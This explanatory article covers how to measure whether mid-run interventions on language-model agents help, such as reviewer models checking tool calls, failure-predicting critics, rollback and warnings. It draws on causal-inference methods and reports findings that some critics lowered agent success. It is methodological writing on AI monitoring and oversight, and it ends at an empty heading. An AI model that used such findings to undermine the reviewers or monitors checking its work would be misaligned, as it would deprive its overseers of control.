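# Testing whether mid-episode interventions change what an AI agent does

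## What it takes to show that an intervention changed a run

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. It reads instructions, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, and uses the results to choose its next step. Users often want to intervene before the agent finishes, by checking an action before it takes effect, sending a hint, warning that the work is going wrong, or changing something in the agent's environment. Showing that an intervention helped requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A log of the agent's work can't settle this alone because it records only what happened.

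Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer asks to cancel an order, and the agent looks up the account, reads the shop's policy and proposes a call to the cancellation tool. Before the call goes through, a reviewer (a person or a stronger model) may check and correct it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as its running example. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first instruction to the final score. An intervention is anything the experimenter inserts, replaces or withholds partway through a run, such as the review. A decision point is a moment picked out by a rule written in advance. If the rule is "every proposed call to the cancellation tool", the moment when the agent proposes the cancellation is a decision point. The history is everything recorded up to that moment, including earlier reviews. The outcome is the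 result being compared, usually success or failure at the end of the run.

A test should check the outcome independently of the agent's own account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and may fail tomorrow at a task it passed today. A success after a review is therefore weak evidence that the review helped, since the run might have succeeded without it.

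### Potential outcomes

At a given decision point, let $Y(1)$ be the run's outcome if the review takes place, and $Y(0)$ its outcome if the call goes straight through. Statisticians call these the run's potential outcomes. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the effect of the review on this run is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, which is 1 if the review turned a failure into a success, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. Nobody can compute this effect for a single run, because only one of the two outcomes is ever observed. If a reviewed run succeeds, we know that $Y(1) = 1$, but the effect could be 1 or 0 because we don't know whether the run would have succeeded without the review.

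Repeating the task does not recover the missing outcome. The model picks its words partly by chance and the environment may behave differently, so a second attempt is a new run. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of agent evaluations, therefore works with averages. For a task $x$ and an agent configuration $a$, $\mu_a(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid x]$ is the expected outcome over many runs, and an effect is a difference between two such expectations. An experiment can estimate that difference without observing both outcomes of any one run, provided the runs that reveal $Y(1)$ and the runs that reveal $Y(0)$ are alike in everything else that affects the outcome.

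Repeated decisions about whether to intervene leave many more potential outcomes unobserved. If the agent proposes five tool calls and each may or may not get a review, there are $2^5 = 32$ patterns of review, each with its own potential outcome, and the run shows only one of those outcomes. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) describes the same problem for patients who receive a series of treatments. With agents, a review can also change how many further calls the agent makes, so the number of later decision points depends partly on earlier interventions. The effect of reviewing the second call also depends on what happens at later calls, so a claim about that effect is incomplete until it states the rule for the continuation, the part of the run that follows the second call.

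### Why flagged runs mislead

Reviewers tend to step in where they see trouble, and this ruins the obvious comparison. Take 100 runs, of which 50 are hard and succeed 20% of the time when left alone, and 50 are easy and succeed 80% of the time. Let a review add exactly 10 points to the chance of success in either kind. Now let the reviewer reach 40 of the hard runs and 10 of the easy ones. The expected counts are these:

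| | Reviewed runs | Successes | Unreviewed runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 40 | 32 |
| All | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 34 (68%) |

Reviewed runs succeed 42% of the time and unreviewed runs 68%, so a review that raises the success rate of every kind of run by 10 points appears to lower it by 26. This is selection bias, and it would remain even with a million runs chosen in the same way. *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes* (Murphy, Van Der Lann and Robins, 2001) describes two sources of it in programmes that fit treatment to need. The rules assign the most treatment to the people in greatest need, and staff judgment then adds unplanned selection.

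The bias can also make an intervention look better than it is. Zhang describes a study by Cho and Park of skills, which are stored instructions that an agent can look up while it works. Runs in which the agent retrieved a skill did better than runs in which it didn't. Yet on the tasks where retrieval occurred, the agent did worse with skills than in paired runs with skills disabled. Both results are possible if the agent mostly retrieved skills on easier tasks, and the paired runs did show a substantial difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. Even the paired comparison does not fully isolate the effect of retrieval, because retrieval happens during the run with skills, and the chance events that led to it may also have affected the result.

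One fix is to record difficulty and compare runs of similar difficulty. In the table, the success rates are 30% and 20% among hard runs and 90% and 80% among easy runs, so the 10-point difference reappears. This works because difficulty is recorded and does not change. Partway through a run, however, the best sign of difficulty is often something that earlier interventions have already changed.

Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, illustrate the problem using a drug for anaemia in dialysis patients. Doctors give higher doses to patients with low red-cell counts, sicker patients tend to have low counts, and earlier doses raise the count. Ignoring the count mixes up the drug's effect with the severity of the illness, but holding it fixed removes any benefit the early doses had through raising it. Holding it fixed can also create a false link between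 early doses and death, because a patient with a given count after a large dose is probably sicker than one who reached the same count without the drug. The same problem arises for agents, with the number of tool errors so far in place of the red-cell count. An early review prevents errors, and errors make later reviews more likely, so comparing runs with equal numbers of errors leaves out the benefit that came from preventing them.

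### Three ways to make the comparison fair

The oldest remedy is to assign whole runs at random, with a coin toss before each run to decide whether the reviewer is on duty throughout or absent throughout. On average the two groups then contain the same mix of hard and easy runs, so in the example above reviewed runs would succeed 60% of the time and unreviewed runs 50%. With 50 runs in each group, however, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, as large as the effect. An 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level requires nearly 400 runs per group. If only one run in five reaches a cancellation, a 10-point effect in those runs shrinks to 2 points across all runs. Analyzing only the runs in which the reviewer stepped in requires the experimenter to also record where the reviewer would have stepped in during the unreviewed runs, because otherwise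 there is no comparison group. The design measures the effect of the reviewing arrangement as a whole and reveals little about which moments mattered.

Random assignment within each run can show the effect of a review at a particular moment. The harness, the software that operates the agent and logs its steps, makes a fresh random draw at every decision point to determine whether a review happens, and the agent carries on from there. Because the draw comes after the history is fixed, it balances everything in that history on average, including errors that earlier reviews prevented or caused and features of the run that nobody measured. A run with eight decision points contributes eight draws but not eight independent results, because all eight share one final outcome. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat the completed run as the unit when they calculate uncertainty. The simple comparison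 measures the effect of a review when later reviews remain random. A shop that plans no later reviews, or a review of every cancellation, needs further modelling to get its answer from the same data.

Replay addresses the missing potential outcome more directly. The experimenter saves the state of the run at the decision point, restores it, and lets the agent continue once with the review and once without. The two continuations share a task, a customer and a history, so they are equally difficult, but their results can still differ by chance. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time from this state with or without the review, and the two continuations are independent. Then a quarter of such pairs will show a failure turned into a success, and another quarter the reverse, even though the intervention does nothing. One flipped result therefore doesn't show that the review had an effect, and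 each branch needs many continuations. Zhang points out that, in general, counts of gains and losses across paired runs measure how often the pairs disagree, not the share of tasks that the intervention made worse on average. Replay also depends on the restored run matching the original, which the experimenter has to check.

### The micro-randomised trial

Most of this theory was developed in medicine and public health. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in the 1920s for randomised experiments with a single treatment, Donald Rubin extended them to non-experimental data, and from 1986 James Robins extended them to sequences of treatments. In 1994 Robins published work on structural nested mean models, which describe how much each treatment in a sequence changes the average outcome, given what came before it. In 2003 Murphy studied rules for adjusting treatment to need. Her motivating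 case was Fast Track, a programme for children at risk of conduct disorders, in which a counsellor scored each family's functioning at the end of a semester. The score set the number of home visits for the next semester at 16, 8 or 4, with the most visits for the families in greatest need. The equivalent for an agent is an intervention policy, a rule that specifies for each history whether to intervene.

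A more recent model for random assignment within a run comes from research on phone apps that prompt people towards healthier behaviour. In *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015), Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues argued that a trial which assigns each person once, at the start, cannot reliably show when a prompt helps. People differ in which prompts they later receive or heed, and randomizing at the start does not protect comparisons based on those differences from bias. They proposed randomizing again at each decision point. Their example, a walking app called HeartSteps, could suggest activity five times a day, each time with a 40% chance, which gives 210 randomizations per person over 42 days. This repetition reduces the number of participants needed. They calculated that 43 would be enough to detect a small effect on the steps a person takes soon after a suggestion, even if people were available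 to receive one only half the time.

That efficiency depends partly on measuring a separate outcome for each prompt within the hour. Sawarni and colleagues apply the design to the review of tool calls, where it is less efficient because an agent's run usually has a single score at the end.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that used this design to test toothbrushing prompts from Oralytics, an app linked to an electric toothbrush. Between September 2023 and July 2024, the trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, with two decisions a day about whether to send a prompt, or up to 140 per person. For each decision, an algorithm calculated the probability of sending a prompt from recorded information, such as the person's brushing over the past week and use of the app the day before, then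 used that probability to choose at random. If the software failed to build a schedule, it used a probability of 50%.

### Four assumptions

Sawarni and colleagues base their analysis on four assumptions, which Murphy had used in much the same form for patients. Two of them, sequential exchangeability and positivity, concern how interventions are assigned, and proper randomization can guarantee both. Randomization can't guarantee the other two, consistency and the absence of interference, because they concern what the intervention is and how far its effects spread.

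Consistency requires the intervention to be one well-defined thing, so that the outcome of a reviewed run is that run's potential outcome under review. A reviewer can approve some calls and rewrite others without violating this, if "review" means whatever that reviewer does. But if the company replaces the reviewing model halfway through the experiment, or if some reviews time out and the call goes through unchecked, "review" covers several different interventions, and the average effect is not the effect of any one of them.

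The toothbrushing trial had a milder case of this problem. The app sent prompts at the brushing times participants had reported before the trial, and nobody updated those times. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day windows with both a prompt and some brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt came. The trial can still give a sound estimate of the effect of scheduling a prompt for the reported time, but this differs from the effect of reminding someone who hasn't brushed yet. To estimate the second effect, an analyst could exclude windows in which the person brushed before the scheduled time, but would need to do this for both prompted and unprompted windows to avoid reintroducing selection bias.

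Sequential exchangeability means that, among runs with the same recorded history, assignment is unrelated to how a run would turn out with or without the intervention. It fails if a supervisor listens in and overrules the coin whenever a customer sounds angry, and the log does not capture tone of voice. Angry customers' runs may go worse for other reasons, and the analysis would wrongly attribute the worse results to the review. The assumption does not require equal chances of assignment. Suppose the table above came from a harness that reviewed hard runs with a chance of 80% and easy runs with a chance of 20%, and recorded those chances. Each run can then be weighted by one over the chance of the assignment it got. The 12 successes among reviewed hard runs count as 15 and the 9 among reviewed easy runs as 45, which makes 60 out of a weighted total of 100. The unreviewed successes count as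 10 and 40, which makes 50 out of 100. Weighting recovers the true effect, a gain of 10 points, from data that had seemed to show a loss of 26.

That calculation breaks down if any of the chances is zero. The positivity assumption rules this out by requiring that, at every history the analysis covers, each option under comparison had some chance of happening. If the shop's policy sends every cancellation above $500 to a reviewer, there are no unreviewed large cancellations to compare with, and any figure for them is extrapolated from smaller ones. Such gaps are sometimes deliberate. HeartSteps never sent a suggestion to someone who was driving, so Klasnja and colleagues define its effect only over moments when the person was available. In long runs, some sequences of options can be too rare to study directly even when positivity holds. With even odds of review at each of ten decision points,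 only about one run in a thousand has no reviews, so the shop would have almost no direct evidence of how its agent does without them.

The remaining assumption is that an intervention in one run does not affect other runs. Suppose two runs share a live stock database. In one run, a reviewer blocks a mistaken cancellation, so the last blue kettle stays with its buyer, and an exchange for a blue kettle then fails in the other run. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed runs counts the first run as a success for the review but does not count the failure it caused against it. One run can also affect another when an agent carries notes from one task to the next, or when a human reviewer learns from early cases.

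The toothbrushing trial linked participants in a subtler way. Trella and colleagues explain that its algorithm pooled everyone's data and updated once a week, so one participant's brushing could alter the chance that another got a prompt. This need not change a prompt's effect on the person who receives it, but the participants' records are not independent, and the margins of error must account for that. Experimenters can avoid most such links between agent runs by giving every run its own copy of the database, clearing the agent's memory between runs, and fixing the chances of review before the first run starts.

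## A failure-predicting critic tested on whole runs

The simplest fair comparison is between whole runs with an intervention and whole runs without one. Vasudev and colleagues made this comparison in *The Intervention Paradox*, published in February 2026. They used a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that follows another model's work and estimates how likely the run is to fail. The critic intervened when its estimate passed a threshold, normally 0.6. It predicted failure well, but one of the three agents lost at least 40% of its successes when the critic supervised it.

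### The critic and the experiment

Vasudev and colleagues report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94 for the critic. The AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case that ended in failure than to a randomly chosen case that ended in success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

A critic can reach a high AUROC just by recognizing hard tasks. If half the tasks nearly always fail and the rest nearly always succeed, a critic given only the task description will rank almost every pair of failed and successful runs correctly, but it will be useless for deciding whether a particular attempt has gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore separates comparisons across tasks from comparisons between successful and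 failed runs of the same model on the same task.

Even a critic that spots real errors may interrupt an agent that was about to fix them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made in web browsers and desktop applications. The agents corrected 725 of them on their own, often within a few steps.

The critic could intervene by rollback, which undid the agent's last action and let it choose again, or by appending a warning that the action might lead to failure. Vasudev and colleagues tried each intervention with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated ones. Their calibration method, temperature scaling, divides the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This keeps the ranking, and so the AUROC, but pulls the probabilities towards 50%, so fewer of them pass the 0.6 threshold. The constant was 8.81 for the agent GLM-4.7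 and only 1.05 for MiniMax-M2.1. Calibration therefore cut interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax.

Qwen-3-8B was the third agent. The tasks came from HotPotQA (100 questions that require facts from several articles), GAIA (30 questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning) and ALFWorld (202 household chores in a simulated home described in text). The agents went through each set three times per condition, with different random seeds, under a cap on steps and a cap on interventions. These are the average success rates, in percent:

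| Agent and benchmark | No critic | Rollback, raw | Rollback, calibrated | Warning, raw | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotPotQA | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| GLM, HotPotQA | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| MiniMax, HotPotQA | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, GAIA | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GLM, GAIA | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
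| MiniMax, GAIA | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| GLM, ALFWorld | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | – | – |

With the critic, MiniMax scored 26 to 29 points lower on HotPotQA and 30 to 34 lower on GAIA, drops far too large to be chance. On HotPotQA, its worst pass without the critic scored 61%, while its best pass with the critic scored 42%. Many of the lost runs gave no answer, and the share of HotPotQA runs without one rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

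One of Qwen's runs shows how that can happen. The question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and the agent answered correctly at once without the critic. When the critic was active, an intervention at the start led the agent to search, and the search triggered another intervention. After three interventions, the agent had used up its 18 steps without answering.

The evidence for the other two agents is weaker. On HotPotQA and GAIA, 15 of their 16 success rates are lower with the critic than without it, and the other is unchanged. But Vasudev and colleagues calculate that the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. Only two of the 16 changes exceed those limits, both for Qwen with warnings on HotPotQA.

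The critic's choice of moment seems to have added little. When Vasudev and colleagues rolled back Qwen's actions on HotPotQA at random moments, as often as the critic would have, Qwen succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 51% when the critic chose the moments. That same setting had scored 54.7% in the main experiment, so a 2-point gap means very little.

The best result was a 2.8-point gain for Qwen on ALFWorld, in the condition that used raw scores and a warning. Vasudev and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.014 but treat the gain as directional evidence because it is below their detection limit. Their tables show p-values before correction for testing several conditions. If 0.014 is uncorrected, correcting for the four conditions raises it to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

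The paper also credits rollback with a gain of 4.7 points on the full ALFWorld set, but its own results show an average gain of about 2 points at best. Rollback raised Qwen's average from 5.8% to 7.9% with raw scores and to 6.9% with calibrated ones, while GLM's averages rose by about 1 point or less. The largest gain in any single pass was 3.5 points.

### Recovery, disruption and the threshold

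To explain when a critic helps, Vasudev and colleagues pair each run without the critic with a run on the same task and seed with it. Let $p$ be the baseline failure rate, the share of runs that fail without the critic. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that become successes with it, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of baseline successes that become failures. The success rate with the critic is then $(1-p)(1-d) + pr$. Subtracting the baseline success rate, $1-p$, leaves the change:

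$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $pr > (1-p)d$, or equivalently when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

When an agent rarely fails, the critic has few failures to fix and many successes it could disrupt, so the same $r$ and $d$ can produce a net gain on hard tasks and a net loss on easy ones. In one pass over HotPotQA, Qwen failed 42 questions and answered 58 correctly. With the critic, it recovered 7 of the failures and lost 11 of the successes, so $r$ was 17%, $d$ was 19%, and the net change was −4 questions. The threshold is 53%, above Qwen's failure rate of 42%.

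The equation holds for any set of paired results, so it doesn't predict anything by itself. To get a prediction before deployment, Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating $r$ and $d$ in a small pilot and applying them to new tasks. Their ALFWorld pilot of 50 tasks gave $p \approx 0.89$, $r \approx 0.12$ and $d \approx 0.56$. Since $p$ is above the threshold of $0.56/0.68 \approx 0.82$, the critic should help. The predicted change is $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$, or +4.5 points.

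On the full set, the effect had the predicted sign but not the predicted size. Calibrated rollback, the paper's recommended method for pilots, gained about 1 point for Qwen and 0.3 for GLM. The pilot was too small to estimate $d$ precisely, because with 50 tasks and a success rate of 11%, each pass contains only five or six successes that an intervention could disrupt.

The formula also predicts the wrong result on GAIA, and Vasudev and colleagues do not discuss this. They pool results from HotPotQA and GAIA into one pair of rates per agent, $r = 0.25$ and $d = 0.15$ for GLM and $r = 0.17$ and $d = 0.22$ for Qwen, which puts the thresholds at about 38% and 56%. Without the critic, GLM failed 66% of the time on GAIA and Qwen 81%, so the formula predicts gains of about 11 and 10 points. Both agents did worse in all four conditions. The pooled counts are also odd, since GLM's include 234 baseline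 failures and 89 successes although it succeeded in 62% of its baseline runs on the two benchmarks. The counts may cover only runs in which the critic intervened. In any case, an agent's $r$ and $d$ do not seem to stay the same from one set of tasks to another.

### What a plain rerun would do

Part of the reason is that $r$ and $d$ also include changes due to chance, as do flipped results in pairs of replayed continuations. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on every task, independently from one attempt to the next, comparing two sets of runs without any intervention gives $r = 0.6$ and $d = 0.4$, with a net change of $0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0$.

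The formula can mislead when an analyst applies those rates to a different set of tasks. The threshold is 0.4, so on harder tasks, where the agent fails 70% of the time, the formula predicts a gain of $0.7 \times 0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.4$, or 30 percentage points, from an intervention that does nothing.

Real agents are more consistent than this, because some tasks are easy for them and others hopeless. If the chance of success on a given task is $q$, two independent attempts go from failure to success with probability $q(1-q)$, and from success to failure with the same probability. The two flows cancel on average, whatever the mix of tasks. With $\mu$ for the average success rate, a rerun without intervention produces

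$$r_0 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{1-\mu}, \qquad d_0 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\mu}$$

Both are zero if every task either always succeeds or always fails.

The sizes of $r_0$ and $d_0$ depend on the agent and the benchmark. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had agents attempt each GAIA question 64 times. They measured consistency by the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than luck within a task. When each outcome is either success or failure, the definitions give $r_0 = (1-\text{ICC})\,\mu$ and $d_0 = (1-\text{ICC})(1-\mu)$.

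On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search succeeded 6.6% of the time, with an ICC of 0.304. Rerunning it would therefore seem to recover about 5% of its failures and disrupt about 65% of its successes. The ALFWorld pilot also had a low success rate, 11%. If its ICC were 0.37, luck alone would produce its 56% disruption rate, so that disruption can't be attributed to the critic without first measuring the ICC or rerunning the agent.

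Coding agents' results vary similarly between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The best and worst passes of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Given five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, leaving 37% with mixed results.

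Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, did not remove the variation. In one example, two such runs matched for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in phrasing. That difference led them to search the code differently, and one run fixed the bug while the other failed.

Results on other benchmarks vary much less between runs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rerunning part of a function-calling benchmark changed the result for only 0.7% to 2.7% of items, depending on the model. The chance component should therefore be measured for each agent and task set.

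### Subtracting the rerun

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of intervening mid-episode on a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. When the simulated arm stalled, a learned corrector controlled it for 40 steps before the policy resumed control. For each starting scene, fixed by a random seed, they compared the policy alone, the policy with the corrector, and a second run of the policy alone.

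When the policy ran alone three times on the same seed, the outcome differed between runs for 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task. This variation came from the policy's random sampling, not the simulator. When Sheng and colleagues also fixed that sampling, all three runs had the same outcome on each of the 100 seeds they tried.

On a task in which the robot hits a block with a hammer, the corrector turned 63.5% of failures into successes, but a plain rerun did so for 43.2% by chance. The corrected recovery rate is the difference, 20.4 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The disruption rate, the share of successes that became failures, was 29.1% with the corrector and 36.8% on a rerun. On a task involving a QR code, the corrector recovered 40.7% of failures, slightly less than the 43.3% recovered by a rerun.

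Subtracting the rerun rates does not change the net effect, because a rerun is not expected to change the overall success rate. It only changes how much of the gain is attributed to repairing failures and how much to preserving successes. For the hammer task, with a baseline success rate of 54%, the raw rates give $0.46 \times 0.635 - 0.54 \times 0.291$, a gain of 13.5 points. The corrected rates give $0.46 \times 0.204 + 0.54 \times 0.076$, also 13.5 points. The other three tasks showed no detectable gain.

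Vasudev and colleagues made no such correction. They counted a recovery whenever the baseline run failed and the matched run with the critic succeeded, and a disruption whenever the reverse happened. Their split of 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions in one pass over HotPotQA could easily be due to chance. If each of the 18 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur almost half the time.

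As a rough substitute for the missing rerun, they report how often each agent would succeed if someone could always pick the better of two completed attempts. For Qwen on HotPotQA this is 68%, against 57% for a single attempt. If both attempts were ordinary runs without the critic, a second try solves another 11% of all tasks, which is 26% of the 43% that Qwen fails. They also calculate that calibrated rollback would raise success to 64.7% if it acted only on runs that were going to fail, which means it would recover 18% of those runs.

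The same arithmetic gives 23% for a second try and 16% for rollback with GLM, and 31% and 11% with MiniMax. For all three agents, a second try would have solved more of the failed tasks than the critic's interventions did, even with perfect knowledge of which runs would fail. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that choosing among finished runs is often better than interrupting them. Their figures also imply that a recovery, as they count it, is no evidence that the intervention repaired anything.

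This estimate may be off because the two attempts presumably used different seeds, while the runs with and without the critic shared one, which may have held some of the randomness fixed. A rerun with the same seed would show whether it did. But a rerun restarts the whole task, whereas rollback retries a single action. Isolating the effect of that retry would require a placebo that replays the action without the critic's advice.

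The critic still lowered MiniMax's average success rate in every condition on both benchmarks, and this difference in averages needs no correction for reruns. The doubt is about the explanation based on fixed recovery and disruption rates, and about using those rates to decide whether to deploy a critic.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tried to prevent random variation between runs instead of subtracting its effect. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, did ALFWorld chores, always choosing its most probable next token. Partway through, the harness showed it an observation that was two steps out of date. They then continued the run twice from the same state, once with a refresh (a second look at the room) and once without. Over 106 tasks, the refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the original observation was correct, the refresh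 repaired 2 runs and spoiled 6.

If a continuation without the refresh always gives the same result, each of these changes is an effect of the refresh. Xiao and colleagues checked that the two branches had identical histories up to the split. But choosing the most probable token did not make the coding agents repeatable, so a second continuation without the refresh would be a useful check. The results also describe only the agent's single most probable path, while an agent in everyday use may sample from many.

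Agent Arena is a public leaderboard based on real users' tasks. Arena, which runs it, states that each session independently draws an agent configuration, so randomization happens once per session and not partway through an agent's work. The first leaderboard varied only the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. Its results therefore estimate how much better a session goes with one orchestrator than another.

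## Reviewing tool calls at random within each run

Because the critic experiment compared whole runs, it could not show which of the critic's interventions did harm. Sawarni and colleagues instead randomized each proposed tool call, sending half on average to a stronger model for review. Reviewing several kinds of tool calls in customer-service tasks helped GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, reviewing lookups made little difference on average, though lookups of account details seem to be an exception.

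### The experiment

The agents worked on two benchmarks. In τ-bench Retail, an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop, looking up accounts and changing orders under the shop's policies. Each run either succeeds or fails. ToolSandbox simulates a phone with 33 tools for changing settings, editing contacts, sending messages, setting reminders and finding information. Its score measures how closely the agent's tool calls, replies and the state of the phone match the task's requirements. An agent can earn partial credit, but certain failures reduce the score to zero.

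Each time an agent proposed a call, the harness paused it and randomly chose, with equal probability, whether to send it for review or execute it directly. The reviewer was GPT-6 Luna with high reasoning. On τ-bench Retail, it could approve the call, replace it, or ask the customer for more information. On ToolSandbox, where agents sometimes propose several calls in one turn, the experiment treated each batch as one decision point. There the reviewer could approve the batch or replace it with a single call or a single message to the user, and it had to cite evidence for any correction. It received the conversation, the proposal, the tool descriptions, and the rules for using the tools. The experiment withheld the phone's hidden state and the scoring targets because a reviewer with the answers would make any review look valuable.

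At each decision point, the harness recorded the proposal, the history and the result of the draw. The analysis describes each history by features that precede the draw, such as the proposed tool, earlier errors, earlier reviews and whether the customer had already confirmed a change. Each agent made 2,280 runs on τ-bench Retail and 3,096 on ToolSandbox. The ToolSandbox runs cover 129 scenarios, each in eight versions, with three attempts per version. The versions differ in which tools are available and whether the tools' names or documentation are scrambled.

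### The effect of one review

Let $g$ stand for the coin-toss rule and $h$ for the history at decision point $t$. Write $Y_t(1;g)$ for the outcome if a review takes place now and the coin tosses continue afterwards, and $Y_t(0;g)$ for the outcome if the call goes straight through and the coin tosses continue. The blip with randomised continuation is the expected difference:

$$b(h;g) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_t(1;g) - Y_t(0;g) \mid H_t = h\,]$$

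The definition of the blip should include the rule for later reviews because reviews can duplicate each other. Suppose a run contains two calls, and it succeeds 50% of the time with no review and 70% of the time if the reviewer checks either call or both. If a coin toss decides whether the reviewer checks the second call, the success rate is 70% when the first call is reviewed and 60%, the average of 50% and 70%, when it isn't. The blip for the first call is therefore 10 points. It would be 20 points if the reviewer never checked the second call, and zero if the reviewer always did.

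Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defined a closely related effect for trials of phone prompts in which the outcome, like an agent's score, is measured only at the end. In one of the paper's examples, the effect also depends on the odds of sending a prompt. If prompts are less effective in close succession, the measured effect of each will be smaller in a trial that sends more of them.

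In another of Qian's examples, interventions remove later opportunities to intervene. Suppose reviewing an agent's tool call adds 10 points, apart from any influence on later reviews, but makes a second call 50 percentage points less likely, and reviewing the second call would add 8 points. If that call has a 50% chance of being reviewed, the lost opportunity subtracts $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 8 = 2$ points, so the blip is $10 - 2 = 8$ points.

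This dependence on the odds comes from averaging over the later coin tosses, which keeps the analysis simple. Estimating the outcome under every possible pattern of reviews would take an enormous number of runs, but averaging leaves only two quantities to estimate for any one call. Qian used the same averaging on data from the HeartSteps walking app and found that activity suggestions early in the trial improved people's habits at the end of the trial more than later suggestions did.

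Exact histories rarely recur, so Sawarni and colleagues average the blip over a group $G$ of decision points, such as all proposed cancellations:

$$\tau(G;g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_g\left[\sum_{t:\,H_t \in G} b(H_t;g)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_g\left[\text{number of decision points in } G\right]}$$

This is an average per call, so a run with eight order lookups counts eight times as much as a run with one. If the agent tends to repeat lookups when it is struggling, the runs that go badly will carry extra weight. The total benefit to the shop also depends on how often the agent proposes such calls, so a large effect on a rare call may be worth less than a small effect on a common one.

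The average gain includes calls that the reviewer approved. If the reviewer approves 80% of proposals, and approval changes nothing, an average gain of 7 points implies an average gain of 35 points on the calls the reviewer changes. But the analyst can't analyze the changed calls as a separate group, because nobody knows which unreviewed calls the reviewer would have changed. The analyst has to define groups using only the proposal and the history.

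### Why earlier reviews do not spoil later comparisons

An early review can change which calls the agent proposes later, but the comparison at each later call stays fair because the harness randomly chooses again whether to review it. Suppose 1,000 runs begin with a customer lookup, and the harness sends 500 of the lookups to review. Reviewed lookups are more often correct, so 450 of those runs go on to propose a cancellation, compared with 350 of the other runs. If each cancellation has an even chance of review, the harness reviews, on average, 225 of the 450 that followed a reviewed lookup and 175 of the 350 that didn't. About 56% of the cancellations in both the reviewed and unreviewed groups then follow a reviewed lookup, so the earlier reviews can't account for a difference between the groups.

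Reviews after the cancellation need no adjustment either, because each later call has the same chance of being reviewed whether or not the cancellation was. If reviewing the cancellation leads to fewer errors, and so to fewer later calls and reviews, those reductions are part of its effect. As with the anaemia drug, holding those errors fixed would hide some of the benefit.

The blip is therefore a difference between two averages that the experiment observes directly:

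$$b(h;g) = m_g(h,1) - m_g(h,0), \qquad m_g(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_g[\,Y \mid H_t = h,\ A_t = a\,]$$

Here $A_t$ is 1 for review and 0 for direct execution. The two averages come from different runs, so the experimenter doesn't have to restore a run and continue it both ways. The method needs many runs, but only a record of the agent's inputs and outputs from each, so it would also work with live customers, whose side of a conversation can't be rewound.

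The design also determines which calls the estimate averages over. In the example, a shop that never reviewed anything would see 700 cancellations per 1,000 runs, none of them after a reviewed lookup. The experiment averages over the 800 cancellations that occur when a coin toss decides whether to review each call, some of them after reviewed lookups. If reviewing a cancellation helps less after a reviewed lookup, the estimate will be too low for a shop that reviews only cancellations.

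### The weighted estimator

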